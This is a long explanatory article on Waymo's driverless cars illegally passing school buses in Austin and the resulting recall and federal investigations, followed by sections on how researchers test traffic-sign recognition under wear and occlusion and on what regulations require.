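The school district in Austin, Texas, was already recording violations with cameras on its buses. On 20 November, the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), saying that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. In one case, a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

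Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. Waymo did not finish updating all its cars until 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software. *Feds ask Waymo* dates all five violations to after 17 November, but the district did not write that.

NHTSA soon became involved in Austin too. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the regulator asked Waymo whether it would pause service as the district had requested, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall in early December but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

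Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. All of them had received the November software update by then, so the recall formally recorded that update and added no further repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software release of 20 August that most of its driverless cars were using by mid-September. This release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. A car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The November update gave staying stopped for a bus priority over moving out of the way.

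If Waymo's account is correct, the system detected the bus, and the fault was in prediction and planning. The rule about not blocking priority vehicles was older than the August release, and Waymo found no such behaviour until the rule began to receive the new predictions. The failure resembles distribution shift because an old component began to receive different inputs, but the bus and its stop arm didn't have to look any different for it to happen.

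The first event that Waymo attributes to the defect also took place on 22 September. The recall report describes a car that slowed to 5 mph in an unnamed city, while NHTSA describes one that stopped in Atlanta. If these are the same incident, Waymo has explained it in two ways, saying that the signals were not visible to the car and that the car was yielding to the bus before it wrongly moved on. Both could be true, because a car may yield to a large stationary vehicle without detecting its signals.

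### What the recall leaves unexplained

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, rejects Waymo's account in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He argues that it doesn't match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. He adds that the cars that stopped and then drove on generally did not reposition themselves to clear the bus's path. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* also reports that some of the cars did not stop.

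The recall report covers cars that were "stopped or stopping", which could include a car that had only begun to slow, but not one that drove past at a steady speed. A car that never slowed might have missed the stop arm, or it might have detected the arm and failed to act on it. A video from the bus looks the same in both cases.

Waymo linked 12 tickets to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November, while the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Delays in issuing tickets may explain some of the difference. But the recall report does not explain the remaining violations, and some of them may have had another cause.

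*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports a different description from Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport. He said that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. Taken literally, this would be a look-alike error, in which the software recognises the red octagon but applies the rule for an ordinary junction. A car with either this error or the fault that Waymo describes would stop and then go, so distinguishing the two would require the logs.

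NHTSA has asked Waymo for such evidence. In its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it requested video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, with matching displays of the car's planned path and the predicted movements of other road users. It also requested views of the perception software's output where these were needed to explain the car's behaviour. These records might show whether the stop arms were visible and whether the software missed them. NHTSA also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped buses and what caused each failure. It did not ask Waymo to replay the scenes with altered images, although Waymo would have had to disclose any such test it had run. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

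### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a car park to test in. Waymo brought two cars, and the session lasted four hours, according to Ekbatani. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions", as Lancefield reports.

The choice of data suggests that Waymo thought its cars might have trouble recognising a bus's signals, in addition to the planning fault described in the recall. Lights differ between bus models, so a network could have learned a perception shortcut, relying on the flashing patterns common in its training data and failing on others. But Waymo has not published any results from the session, and it may have collected the data as a precaution.

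Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed the session. Waymo would have needed time to train and release software that used the new data, so these violations don't show that the data were useless. A violation on 1 December is better evidence that the November update had not solved the problem. The district's police chief told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*) that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

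### The question the car sent on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the clearest published account of any of the Austin incidents.

At about 7:55 in the morning on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody in it approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus,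 four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody crashed.

The car stopped, and the question it sent shows that its software had treated a school bus with active signals as a real possibility. It moved only after a person gave the wrong answer, so the incident doesn't show a perception shortcut. It doesn't rule out a perception problem either, because the NTSB has not explained why the software needed help with flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight. An unfamiliar light pattern or the distance across the road could have lowered the software's confidence, or Waymo may require confirmation in such cases.

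School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings in its headline. The worker answered immediately before the car moved, but the NTSB is still determining the probable cause, which could include the design of the question, the images the worker received, and the weight the software gave to the answer. The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have referred to either.

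Stopping and asking was a sensible response to uncertainty, but accepting a single "No" was not, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the probability that the signals are active, L the cost of passing a bus that is loading children, and w the cost of waiting for no reason. Driving on has the lower expected cost only if

p · L < (1 − p) · w, or p < w/(w + L)

Suppose that passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as costly as an unnecessary wait. The car should then drive on only if p is below about 0.1%. Suppose also that the software starts at 50%, and that a worker gives the wrong answer to such questions 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

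0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 2%

This is 20 times the limit. With these invented figures, a single answer would be enough only if the worker were wrong no more than about once in 1,000 times. A second worker could reduce the risk if the two made their mistakes independently. Waiting is simpler, because the bus will eventually fold in its stop arms and leave.

### The second federal inquiry

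Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a route for students with special needs. Another violation followed on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The agency is also reviewing other failures in the city, including vehicles that drove past lowered railway crossing arms. No cause has been established for those either. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report on the buses to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

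On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will assess whether the November 2025 update was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. It kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

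Most of the incidents could have happened after the update even if it had worked fairly well. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened the query about 50 weeks after that. If weekly incidents had fallen by 80%, there would still have been slightly more in those 50 weeks than in the first nine. Violations continued, so the update did not eliminate the behaviour, but NHTSA's statement is not enough to determine how much it helped.

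The Austin school district's public count of violations rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period of about eight weeks. If holidays took up three of those weeks, that is about one violation per school week, compared with 1.5 before. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight violations, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The counts are therefore too small to show that the November update helped.

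Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets between August and early March. Since 24 violations had been recorded by mid-January, this suggests only about one more in the next seven weeks, compared with about ten at the old rate. The problem in Austin seems to have become much rarer, but only about two months after the update that was supposed to fix it. Later software changes could explain the drop, as could a change in how often Waymo's cars met school buses.

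The Austin figures also suggest that NHTSA has information the public lacks. At least 14 of the city's violations came before Waymo finished the update, and at most about 12 of those on public record came after it. If most of NHTSA's incidents are from the later period, its total probably includes incidents in other cities or ones that did not lead to a ticket. The total may also leave out some early Austin cases, since Bot Mutiny found only eight citations from the district listed in the filing.

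### Are Waymo's cars worse than human drivers?

Axios reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and that it believed the update had made its cars better than people around school buses. The crash figure, if correct, is important because the purpose of stopping for a school bus is to avoid hitting a child. But it is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and so little of that driving is around stopped school buses that the average could be good even if the cars performed poorly there. Waymo published no comparable figure for school buses with either claim.

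Waymo reported no collisions from the defect described in the recall. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, faster than its car did (Education Week, 2026). NHTSA is investigating that collision separately, and nothing published so far connects it with a stop sign or stop arm.

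Human drivers commit nearly all of the recorded school bus violations in Austin. In a statement that Koopman quotes, Pickford put the total at more than 7,000, of which 24 involved Waymo cars. That is about 0.34%. It doesn't follow that Waymo's cars are safer, because they also make up a small share of the traffic. A fair comparison requires exposure, meaning the number of times each group met a stopped school bus:

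relative violation rate = share of violations / share of encounters with stopped buses

Waymo's cars would break the law 3.4 times as often as the average vehicle if they accounted for 0.1% of encounters with stopped school buses, and about a third as often if they accounted for 1%. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each of its vehicles had had, but the comparison would also require an estimate for human drivers.

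Koopman tries to compare violations per vehicle. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations are equal to 12% of its fleet, while he puts the share of human drivers caught at around 1%. But a robotaxi may be on the road for most of the day and a private car for an hour. If the average robotaxi met 12 times as many stopped buses as the average private car, the two would have the same rate of violations per stopped bus. His calculation shows that Waymo's small share of total violations is no defence, but it can't show that its cars are worse than human drivers.

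His other argument doesn't depend on exposure in the same way. Pickford said that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first half of the school year did not receive a second ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning", as he told The Texas Tribune. A ticket changes one person's behaviour, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a violation by one car is a sign that the others may do the same. The company can correct the whole fleet at once, or leave every car with the same fault. Waymo paid each of the district's tickets on time, which Pickford took as proof that it knew about the violations.

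Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but the recall report describes a single update. His main proposal, which doesn't depend on that count, is that Waymo remove loading and unloading buses from its operational design domain until it can show that its cars handle them. It could do so by avoiding bus routes at school hours, for instance. A company can take this step before it knows whether perception or planning is at fault. Waymo never agreed to Austin's request for a pause at school hours, but it took a similar step in 2026 after problems around construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later.

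## How do researchers test for these failures?

Unlike the investigators in Austin, researchers who test sign recognition can choose the signs beforehand, change one thing at a time and repeat the test. They have four main methods, which differ in what can be concluded from a failure.

| Method | What a failure can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of naturally damaged signs | The model fails on damage that occurs on real roads | Which part of the damage caused it, as light, angle and background also vary |
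| Digital changes to clean images | The change caused the failure, because the rest of the image is identical | Whether real damage looks like the change |
| Simulation | The change caused the failure, and at what distance, speed and weather | Whether the model would do the same with a real camera |
| Physical signs on a test track | A real camera and the software behind it fail on a real object | How often this happens elsewhere, with other signs |

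### Photographs of damaged signs

Only photographs of naturally damaged signs are certain to show realistic wear, and they are scarce. The most useful recent set, released with *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (Mok, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), contains 970 pairs of photographs from National Highways, a UK road authority. Each pair shows one sign undamaged and again at a later inspection, with labels such as aged, dirty, deformed or vandalised. About four in ten signs had a defect. The team trained models to classify the defects but did not test whether a vehicle could still identify the signs.

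The pairs would suit such a test because each sign is compared with itself. Suppose a model classifies both photographs of 100 aged signs (all figures are invented). It is correct on only the earlier photograph for 12 signs, on only the later one for 2, and on both or neither for the other 86. Its accuracy is therefore 10 percentage points lower on the later photographs. If ageing made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

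The light, season and camera position may also have changed between visits. Researchers can estimate the effect of these changes from the signs that stayed undamaged. If accuracy on those signs drops by 3 points between visits, ageing probably accounts for about 7 of the 10 points.

Other recent collections are less suitable. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) uses 706 images of damaged signs, but 300 of them are digitally altered, and only 89 are photographs taken for the project. Its model also assesses a sign's condition instead of reading the sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* includes a "low-clarity" test, on which the best of 19 models scored 93.1%, compared with 95.3% on the full test set. Low clarity means a cropped image smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, so the test measures the effect of small image size rather than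 fading or occlusion.

Qualcomm's recordings contain many signs partly hidden by real objects, and Lazar and colleagues label how much of each sign is hidden. They don't report detection scores for each level. They describe using the labels to exclude from their benchmarks any sign whose defining features are hidden, but they also write that they evaluated all objects up to 200 metres without any filtering, so it is unclear whether their miss rate of 0.49% includes heavily hidden signs.

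### Adding the damage digitally

*Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) describes CURE-TSD, a video dataset in which digital effects make signs harder to see. The team started with 98 clean clips of 300 frames each, half from street recordings in Belgium and half from a virtual city they built in a game engine. They used visual effects software to add 12 kinds of difficulty at five levels each, much as in the still-image dataset CURE-TSR, but added haze only to the street clips. The finished dataset has 5,733 videos, with 14 types of sign and about 1.7 million frames.

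The team set the levels by eye. Level 1 leaves signs as visible to a person as before, while level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see. The detector may therefore miss a sign at level 5 because the image has lost too much information, but a miss at level 1 is the detector's failure.

Nineteen teams entered a 2017 competition based on these videos. The winning detector found 32% of the signs (a recall of 0.32), and 55% of its detections were correct (a precision of 0.55). Across the four best entries, severe conditions lowered precision by 0.17 and recall by 0.28 on average. Detectors have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest.

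In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) compared the two best entries on the street videos alone. When the effects software removed colour, the winning detector's precision and recall both fell to zero, while the runner-up's scores changed by no more than 10%. They conclude that the winner relied heavily on colour and the runner-up much less. Averaging the two detectors gives an 82% loss of recall, which does not represent either detector's result.

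The conclusion is plausible, but the winning detector's score of zero could also have come from a fault in how it sorted videos. It first classified each video by its type of difficulty, then used a version of its sign-finding network specific to that type. It also scored zero in rain, which is hard to explain by colour alone. The runner-up's stability is weak evidence too, because it found only 7% of the signs even in clean street videos.

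### From the simulator to the road

Because CURE-TSD has both street and virtual clips, Temel and colleagues could check whether the two gave similar results. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of scores:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If the items are in the same order in both sets, ρ is 1. With five items, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers ρ to 0.9. Averaged over the types of difficulty, the correlation between street and virtual results was 0.915 for recall and 0.781 for precision. The team concluded that simulator tests can predict how reliable a detector will be in similar real conditions.

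A rank correlation can help predict which conditions are worse, but not how often a detector will fail. Suppose recall falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 in a simulator as conditions worsen, and from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.1 on the road. The order is the same, so ρ is 1, even though the detector misses far more signs on the road than in the simulator.

The "real" videos in this comparison show Belgian streets, but their snow, rain and loss of colour come from the same effects software used in the virtual city. The high correlation is therefore evidence that virtual streets can stand in for real ones, but not that digital snow or fading affects a detector as the real thing does. To test that, researchers would have to photograph damaged signs, reproduce the same signs and damage in the simulator, and compare the detector's failure rates directly.

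In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) tried to make the damage itself more realistic. Their dataset contains 105,500 computer-generated images of 211 German sign classes, 500 per class. For each image, a program fades the colours by an amount based on measurements of real worn signs, then marks areas of dirt and old stickers. A neural network trained on more than 200 worn signs turns the result into a detailed surface. The program then places the sign in a 3D scene, often with a tree that can cast a shadow on it, and adds camera effects such as noise and motion blur.

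The researchers trained the same type of classifier on their dataset and on GTSRB, the benchmark of real photographs, and tested each trained classifier on both datasets. They used the 43 classes that the two datasets share.

| Training images | Accuracy on Synset Signset Germany | Accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Synset Signset Germany | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| GTSRB | 89.4% | 99.9% |

The classifier trained on real photographs from GTSRB got 10.6% of the synthetic signs wrong, compared with 0.1% of the signs in GTSRB. The classifier trained on synthetic images got 99.5% of the synthetic signs right, so nearly all of those images must contain enough information to identify the sign, and the GTSRB classifier failed to use it. Wear may not be the main reason, since the synthetic images also differ from GTSRB in their lighting, camera angles and rendering.

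A third dataset, CATERED, consists of images from CARLA, the simulator that NIST used for its stop sign tests. The GTSRB classifier got only 77.1% of these right. A detector that misses a faded sign in CARLA may therefore be reacting to the graphics, so the miss is weak evidence that fading caused the failure unless the same detector recognises a clean sign in the same scene.

Sielemann and colleagues consider their images realistic enough for training but write that test data must meet considerably higher requirements. Their wear model does not distinguish between types of damage, and they did not simulate retroreflection, so the dataset can't show how a worn sign looks in headlights. The pipeline's advantage is that researchers can change one factor at a time. In a demonstration, the team increased only the motion blur and measured how a classifier's performance declined. Researchers could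 test the effect of fading in the same way.

### Real signs on a test track

On a test track, engineers can swap a new sign face and a weathered one on the same post in random order and drive past each. This keeps the camera, route and background the same, and the wear is real. The road tests by Bayzidi and colleagues and by NIST were less complete because they tested whether research software recognised a sign, not whether a car would stop.

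Outsiders can also test a commercial car on a track, because they don't need access to its software to see whether it stops. The sign must not be on the car's stored map, or the car may stop without having recognised it. There should also be no other cars, stop line or junction for the car to react to. The test should include runs past a blank board, so that a car that stops for any object on a post does not pass. Even then, a failure to stop doesn't show which part of the system, from the camera to the brakes, went wrong.

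### Isolating a colour shortcut

NIST's test with an altered sign did not show whether colour, contrast or texture confused the detectors. A test for a colour shortcut has to vary colour independently of the other cues. It needs four versions of each stop sign: red or faded, each with the outline visible or masked. The word "STOP", the size and the background stay the same. The model and a group of people then identify the sign in every version.

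A researcher can mask the sign's outline by drawing a grey ring over its edge, leaving only a round area with the word "STOP" visible. The ring is unfamiliar and could affect recognition, so images with a visible outline should have the same kind of ring just outside the sign's edge.

Fading also reduces contrast. In the earlier colour example, it lowered the difference in grey level between the letters and background from 154 to 72. Researchers can make another version of the sign with this lower contrast but full colour by keeping the original red background and darkening the letters to (148, 148, 148). If the model recognises this version but not the faded one, low contrast alone does not explain the failure.

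People should see the same cropped images as the model, at the same resolution. Both sets should include other signs, some of them faded, so that "stop" is not always the right answer. The results might look like this (all figures invented):

| Version of the stop sign | Model | Same model, also trained on faded signs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, outline visible | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Red, outline masked | 94% | 93% | 97% |
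| Faded, outline visible | 55% | 94% | 97% |
| Faded, outline masked | 20% | 85% | 93% |

With the outline visible, fading lowers the model's score by 43 percentage points and people's by 2. People could still read the faded signs, so the 41-point difference comes from the model failing to use information that was there. Masking the outline lowers the model's score by only 4 points on red signs but by 35 on faded ones. The model can therefore use the outline, but the outline does not make up for the missing red.

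The model trained on faded signs provides a second check. A score of 94% would show that a network can extract the word from so few pixels. Human success alone would leave that in doubt, because people have a lifetime of experience with worn objects. The retrained model's success would also show that the information was still in the image, even if people had failed to read it. If both failed, information loss would be the likelier explanation, though a better model might still succeed.

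Retraining on digitally faded stop signs can produce a new shortcut. If no other signs in the training set are faded, the model may learn to identify stop signs by their pink colour. The training set therefore needs other faded red signs, such as "no entry" signs. The final test needs photographs of real worn signs, in case the model has learned to rely on traces left by the digital fading.

### Scoring the worst group

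The result for faded signs can still disappear in an average, so a test should also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group of test images the model handles worst. Take a test set of 10,000 signs in four groups, with invented results:

| Group | Signs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 8,955 | 99.5% |
| Faded | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Partly hidden | 350 | 301 | 86% |
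| Faded and partly hidden | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,816 | 98.2% |

The average accuracy is 98.2% and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. The worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer had recorded only whether each sign was partly hidden, the worst group would have been the 400 partly hidden signs, with an accuracy of 80%, and the developer would have missed the combination with 40% accuracy.

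Finer groups contain fewer signs, which makes their accuracy estimates less certain. If a model gets 20 out of 50 signs right, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 26% and 54%. The lowest group score may also be low by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has ten signs, there is a 77% chance that at least one group will score 70% or less. A developer should therefore confirm a poor group result on new signs before concluding that the model has a specific weakness.

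### Scoring the distance

Accuracy on single images also doesn't show when a detector misses the sign during an approach. A car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten frames a second records about 50 frames between 80 and 10 metres from the sign. If one detector misses only the first ten frames and another misses only the ten between 45 and 31 metres, both are right in 80% of the frames. The car needs about 39 metres for an ordinary stop. The first detector recognises the sign from 66 metres onwards, which is early enough, but the second loses it just when the car needs to brake.

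A better score is the recognition distance, the distance from which the system identifies the sign correctly and continues to do so. Testers can then report the share of approaches in which this distance exceeds the stopping distance. They should run the complete system, including its tracker, because a tracker that retains the detection from 50 metres could make up for the gap in the second detector's recognition.

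A detector's score at a given distance can differ greatly from its overall score. Lazar and colleagues report an overall average precision of 0.55 for a detector that locates signs in three dimensions from a single lidar sweep. It scores 0.65 within 50 metres, 0.52 between 50 and 100 metres, and 0.14 beyond 150 metres. A second version scores higher at every range, but it also uses ten later sweeps, which a moving car would not have yet.

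Tests on single images can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) added 13 kinds of simulated camera failure, in 103 configurations, to three sign datasets. Classifiers that combined several frames of the same sign were significantly more robust than those that used one. Combining frames may help less with a faded sign, although later frames show the lettering in more detail.

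### How many faded signs are enough?

A detector that recognises every faded sign in a test may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a detector recognises every sign in a test of n faded signs, researchers can say with about 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A perfect score on 100 faded signs therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, a detector must recognise about 3,000 faded signs without a failure. If it fails once, the test needs about 4,740 signs to support the same claim. Even a detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of at least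 one failure in 3,000 trials.

The trials have to be independent, and frames of the same sign are not. If a detector misses a pale sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Suppose a test has n images, with m images of each sign, and the failures on images of the same sign have a correlation of r. The test is then worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent trials. With 3,000 images, 30 of each sign and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 194 trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. If all 30 images of a sign always succeed or fail together, there are only 100 trials, one for each sign.

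Temel and colleagues note that GTSRB contains 30 images of each physical sign by design, so its 12,630 test images show only about 421 signs. Even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 0.7% on the error rate for signs like those in the benchmark, few of which are stop signs. CURE-TSD has about 2.2 million sign labels, but all its street videos come from 49 clips cut from four recordings.

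Repeated runs on a test track have the same problem. At two minutes each, 3,000 runs would take about 100 hours, which is feasible for a manufacturer. But if the track has only ten faded signs, the runs measure only how reliably the car recognises those ten. A perfect record would still be compatible with failure on 26% of other faded signs.

Finding 3,000 different faded signs is the hard part. If 1% of stop signs have lost their red, a random survey would have to cover about 300,000 to find that many. The collection from Mok and colleagues has fewer than 400 damaged signs, counting every type of sign and damage.

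A simulator can generate 3,000 differently worn stop signs, but the bound of 1 in 1,000 would apply to signs on the road only if the simulated wear matched real wear in both appearance and frequency. The network that generates the wear in Synset Signset Germany was trained on just over 200 real signs, which may not have included the rarer kinds of damage.

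## What testing do laws, standards and rating schemes require?

None of the main laws, standards or rating schemes has a set test with a faded or partly hidden stop sign. Testing a car on thousands of different faded signs is expensive, and current rules give manufacturers little reason to do it.

| Regime | Vehicles | Is sign recognition tested? | Faded or hidden signs | Who tests | What counts as a pass |
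|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU speed assistance rules (2021/1958) | New cars, vans, buses and lorries | Yes, speed limit signs | Excluded | A test organisation working for the approval authority | Every sign in a short test, and the correct limit for 90% of the distance on a road test |
| EU automated driving rules (2022/1426) | Driverless vehicles in set areas, on set routes or in car parks | Yes, speed limit signs; others if the authority asks | No set test, but the authority may add one | The manufacturer, then the authority or its test organisation | Meeting the general requirements; no success rate for signs |
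| UN rules on automated driving (2026) | Automated passenger and goods vehicles | No set sign test | Left to the manufacturer's safety case | The manufacturer, with outside review | At least the safety of a competent and careful human driver |
| Euro NCAP (2026) | New cars | Yes, within the speed assistance score | No separate score | Euro NCAP's test laboratories | Points towards a star rating; no pass mark |
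| US federal rules | All new vehicles | No | No | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | No requirement for signs; the regulator acts on defects |
| Chinese track-test standard (GB/T 41798-2022) | Automated vehicles | Yes, including speed limit and stop signs | No set test | Test organisations | The correct response, such as stopping at the line |

### Speed limit signs in good condition

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which governs intelligent speed assistance systems, contains the most detailed sign test of any regime in the table, but it covers only speed limits. These systems display the current speed limit and either warn a driver who exceeds it or hold the car back.

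In a short test, the test organisation chooses at least three different speed limit signs and places them where the car's map doesn't show them, so that the map can't make up for a poor camera. The system must display the correct limit within two seconds of passing each sign. A system that misreads one in five types of sign would still read three randomly chosen types correctly about half the time. The manufacturer has to supply documents showing that the system recognises the other types.

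A separate test covers 400 km of public roads. Urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% must be in darkness. The score is

success rate = distance with the correct limit / total distance

The system must be correct over at least 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road, so it can be wrong for 40 km and still pass. It is allowed to use its map. Because the score is based on distance, a missed sign lowers it in proportion to the length of road the sign governs. Missing the sign for a 300-metre school zone would lower the score by less than 0.1 percentage points.

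Both tests exclude signs with significant damage, and the regulation gives fading, reduced retroreflectivity and vandalism as examples. They also exclude signs even partly covered by foliage, snow or dirt. The weather must not affect visibility, and the car must have a clear view of the sign for at least one second. The road test score appears to exclude stretches governed by a badly faded sign, so a system could miss every such sign and still score 100%.

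There is a case for the exclusion, because manufacturers don't control how well councils maintain their signs, and laboratories can repeat a test more easily with clean signs than with damaged ones. The regulation also requires manufacturers to minimise errors in real driving, but it sets no numerical limit. It doesn't define how much fading is significant either, so two testers could disagree about the same sign.

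A pass is also weak evidence that a car will recognise stop signs in time. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in the two seconds after it passes a sign. That delay is acceptable for a speed limit, but a car making an ordinary stop from that speed has to recognise a stop sign about 39 metres before reaching it.

### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, between fixed points or while parking. These vehicles must detect and respond to traffic signs and obey the traffic rules of the country they are in. On the road, the approval authority must carry out or witness a test with different speed limit signs, and must watch the vehicle at junctions with "different rights of way". Such a junction could have a stop sign, but the regulation doesn't require one.

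Each of these road tests has to include a run without a vehicle in front, which could expose a network that stops only because other cars do.

Authorities must check some scenarios that are difficult for perception, such as an object that is hard to detect. They may also request scenarios that are not on the list, provided these fall within the vehicle's operational design domain. One inspector could therefore test a vehicle with a faded stop sign, while another could approve a similar vehicle without that test.

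The regulation sets no success rate for signs. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk compared with a human-driven one, and a footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Simulation can support this claim but can't replace the required physical tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed these rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking. The change was a step towards letting manufacturers sell vehicles with that feature in unlimited numbers. Other driverless uses are still limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The new tests include objects that contrast weakly with their background, but no traffic signs. In another test, an engineer covers one of the car's sensors to see whether the system reacts safely. A system can often detect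 a covered sensor because the image goes dark or stops changing, but a branch over a sign produces no such signal because the camera is working normally.

Driver assistance systems have separate rules. Manufacturers in the EU that fit such a system must follow United Nations Regulation No. 171. Under this regulation, the driver always remains responsible, so the rules rely on the driver to catch a stop sign that the system misses.

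### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations of this kind. There are two because countries belong to different agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each signatory decides how to bring it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals.

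Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object before then.

Both texts differ from the EU's speed limit test. The global regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system and to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles after release and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the text emphasises the safety case instead of prescribing a single performance figure.

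The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This could be demanding for faded stop signs, which such a driver would usually read. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is proposed guidance, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the benchmark and does not treat any one approach as better. A manufacturer might compare its cars with human drivers only on total crashes, rather than sign by sign. Its car could then meet the benchmark as the manufacturer applies it while regularly driving past faded stop signs, provided that it crashed less often than people do elsewhere.

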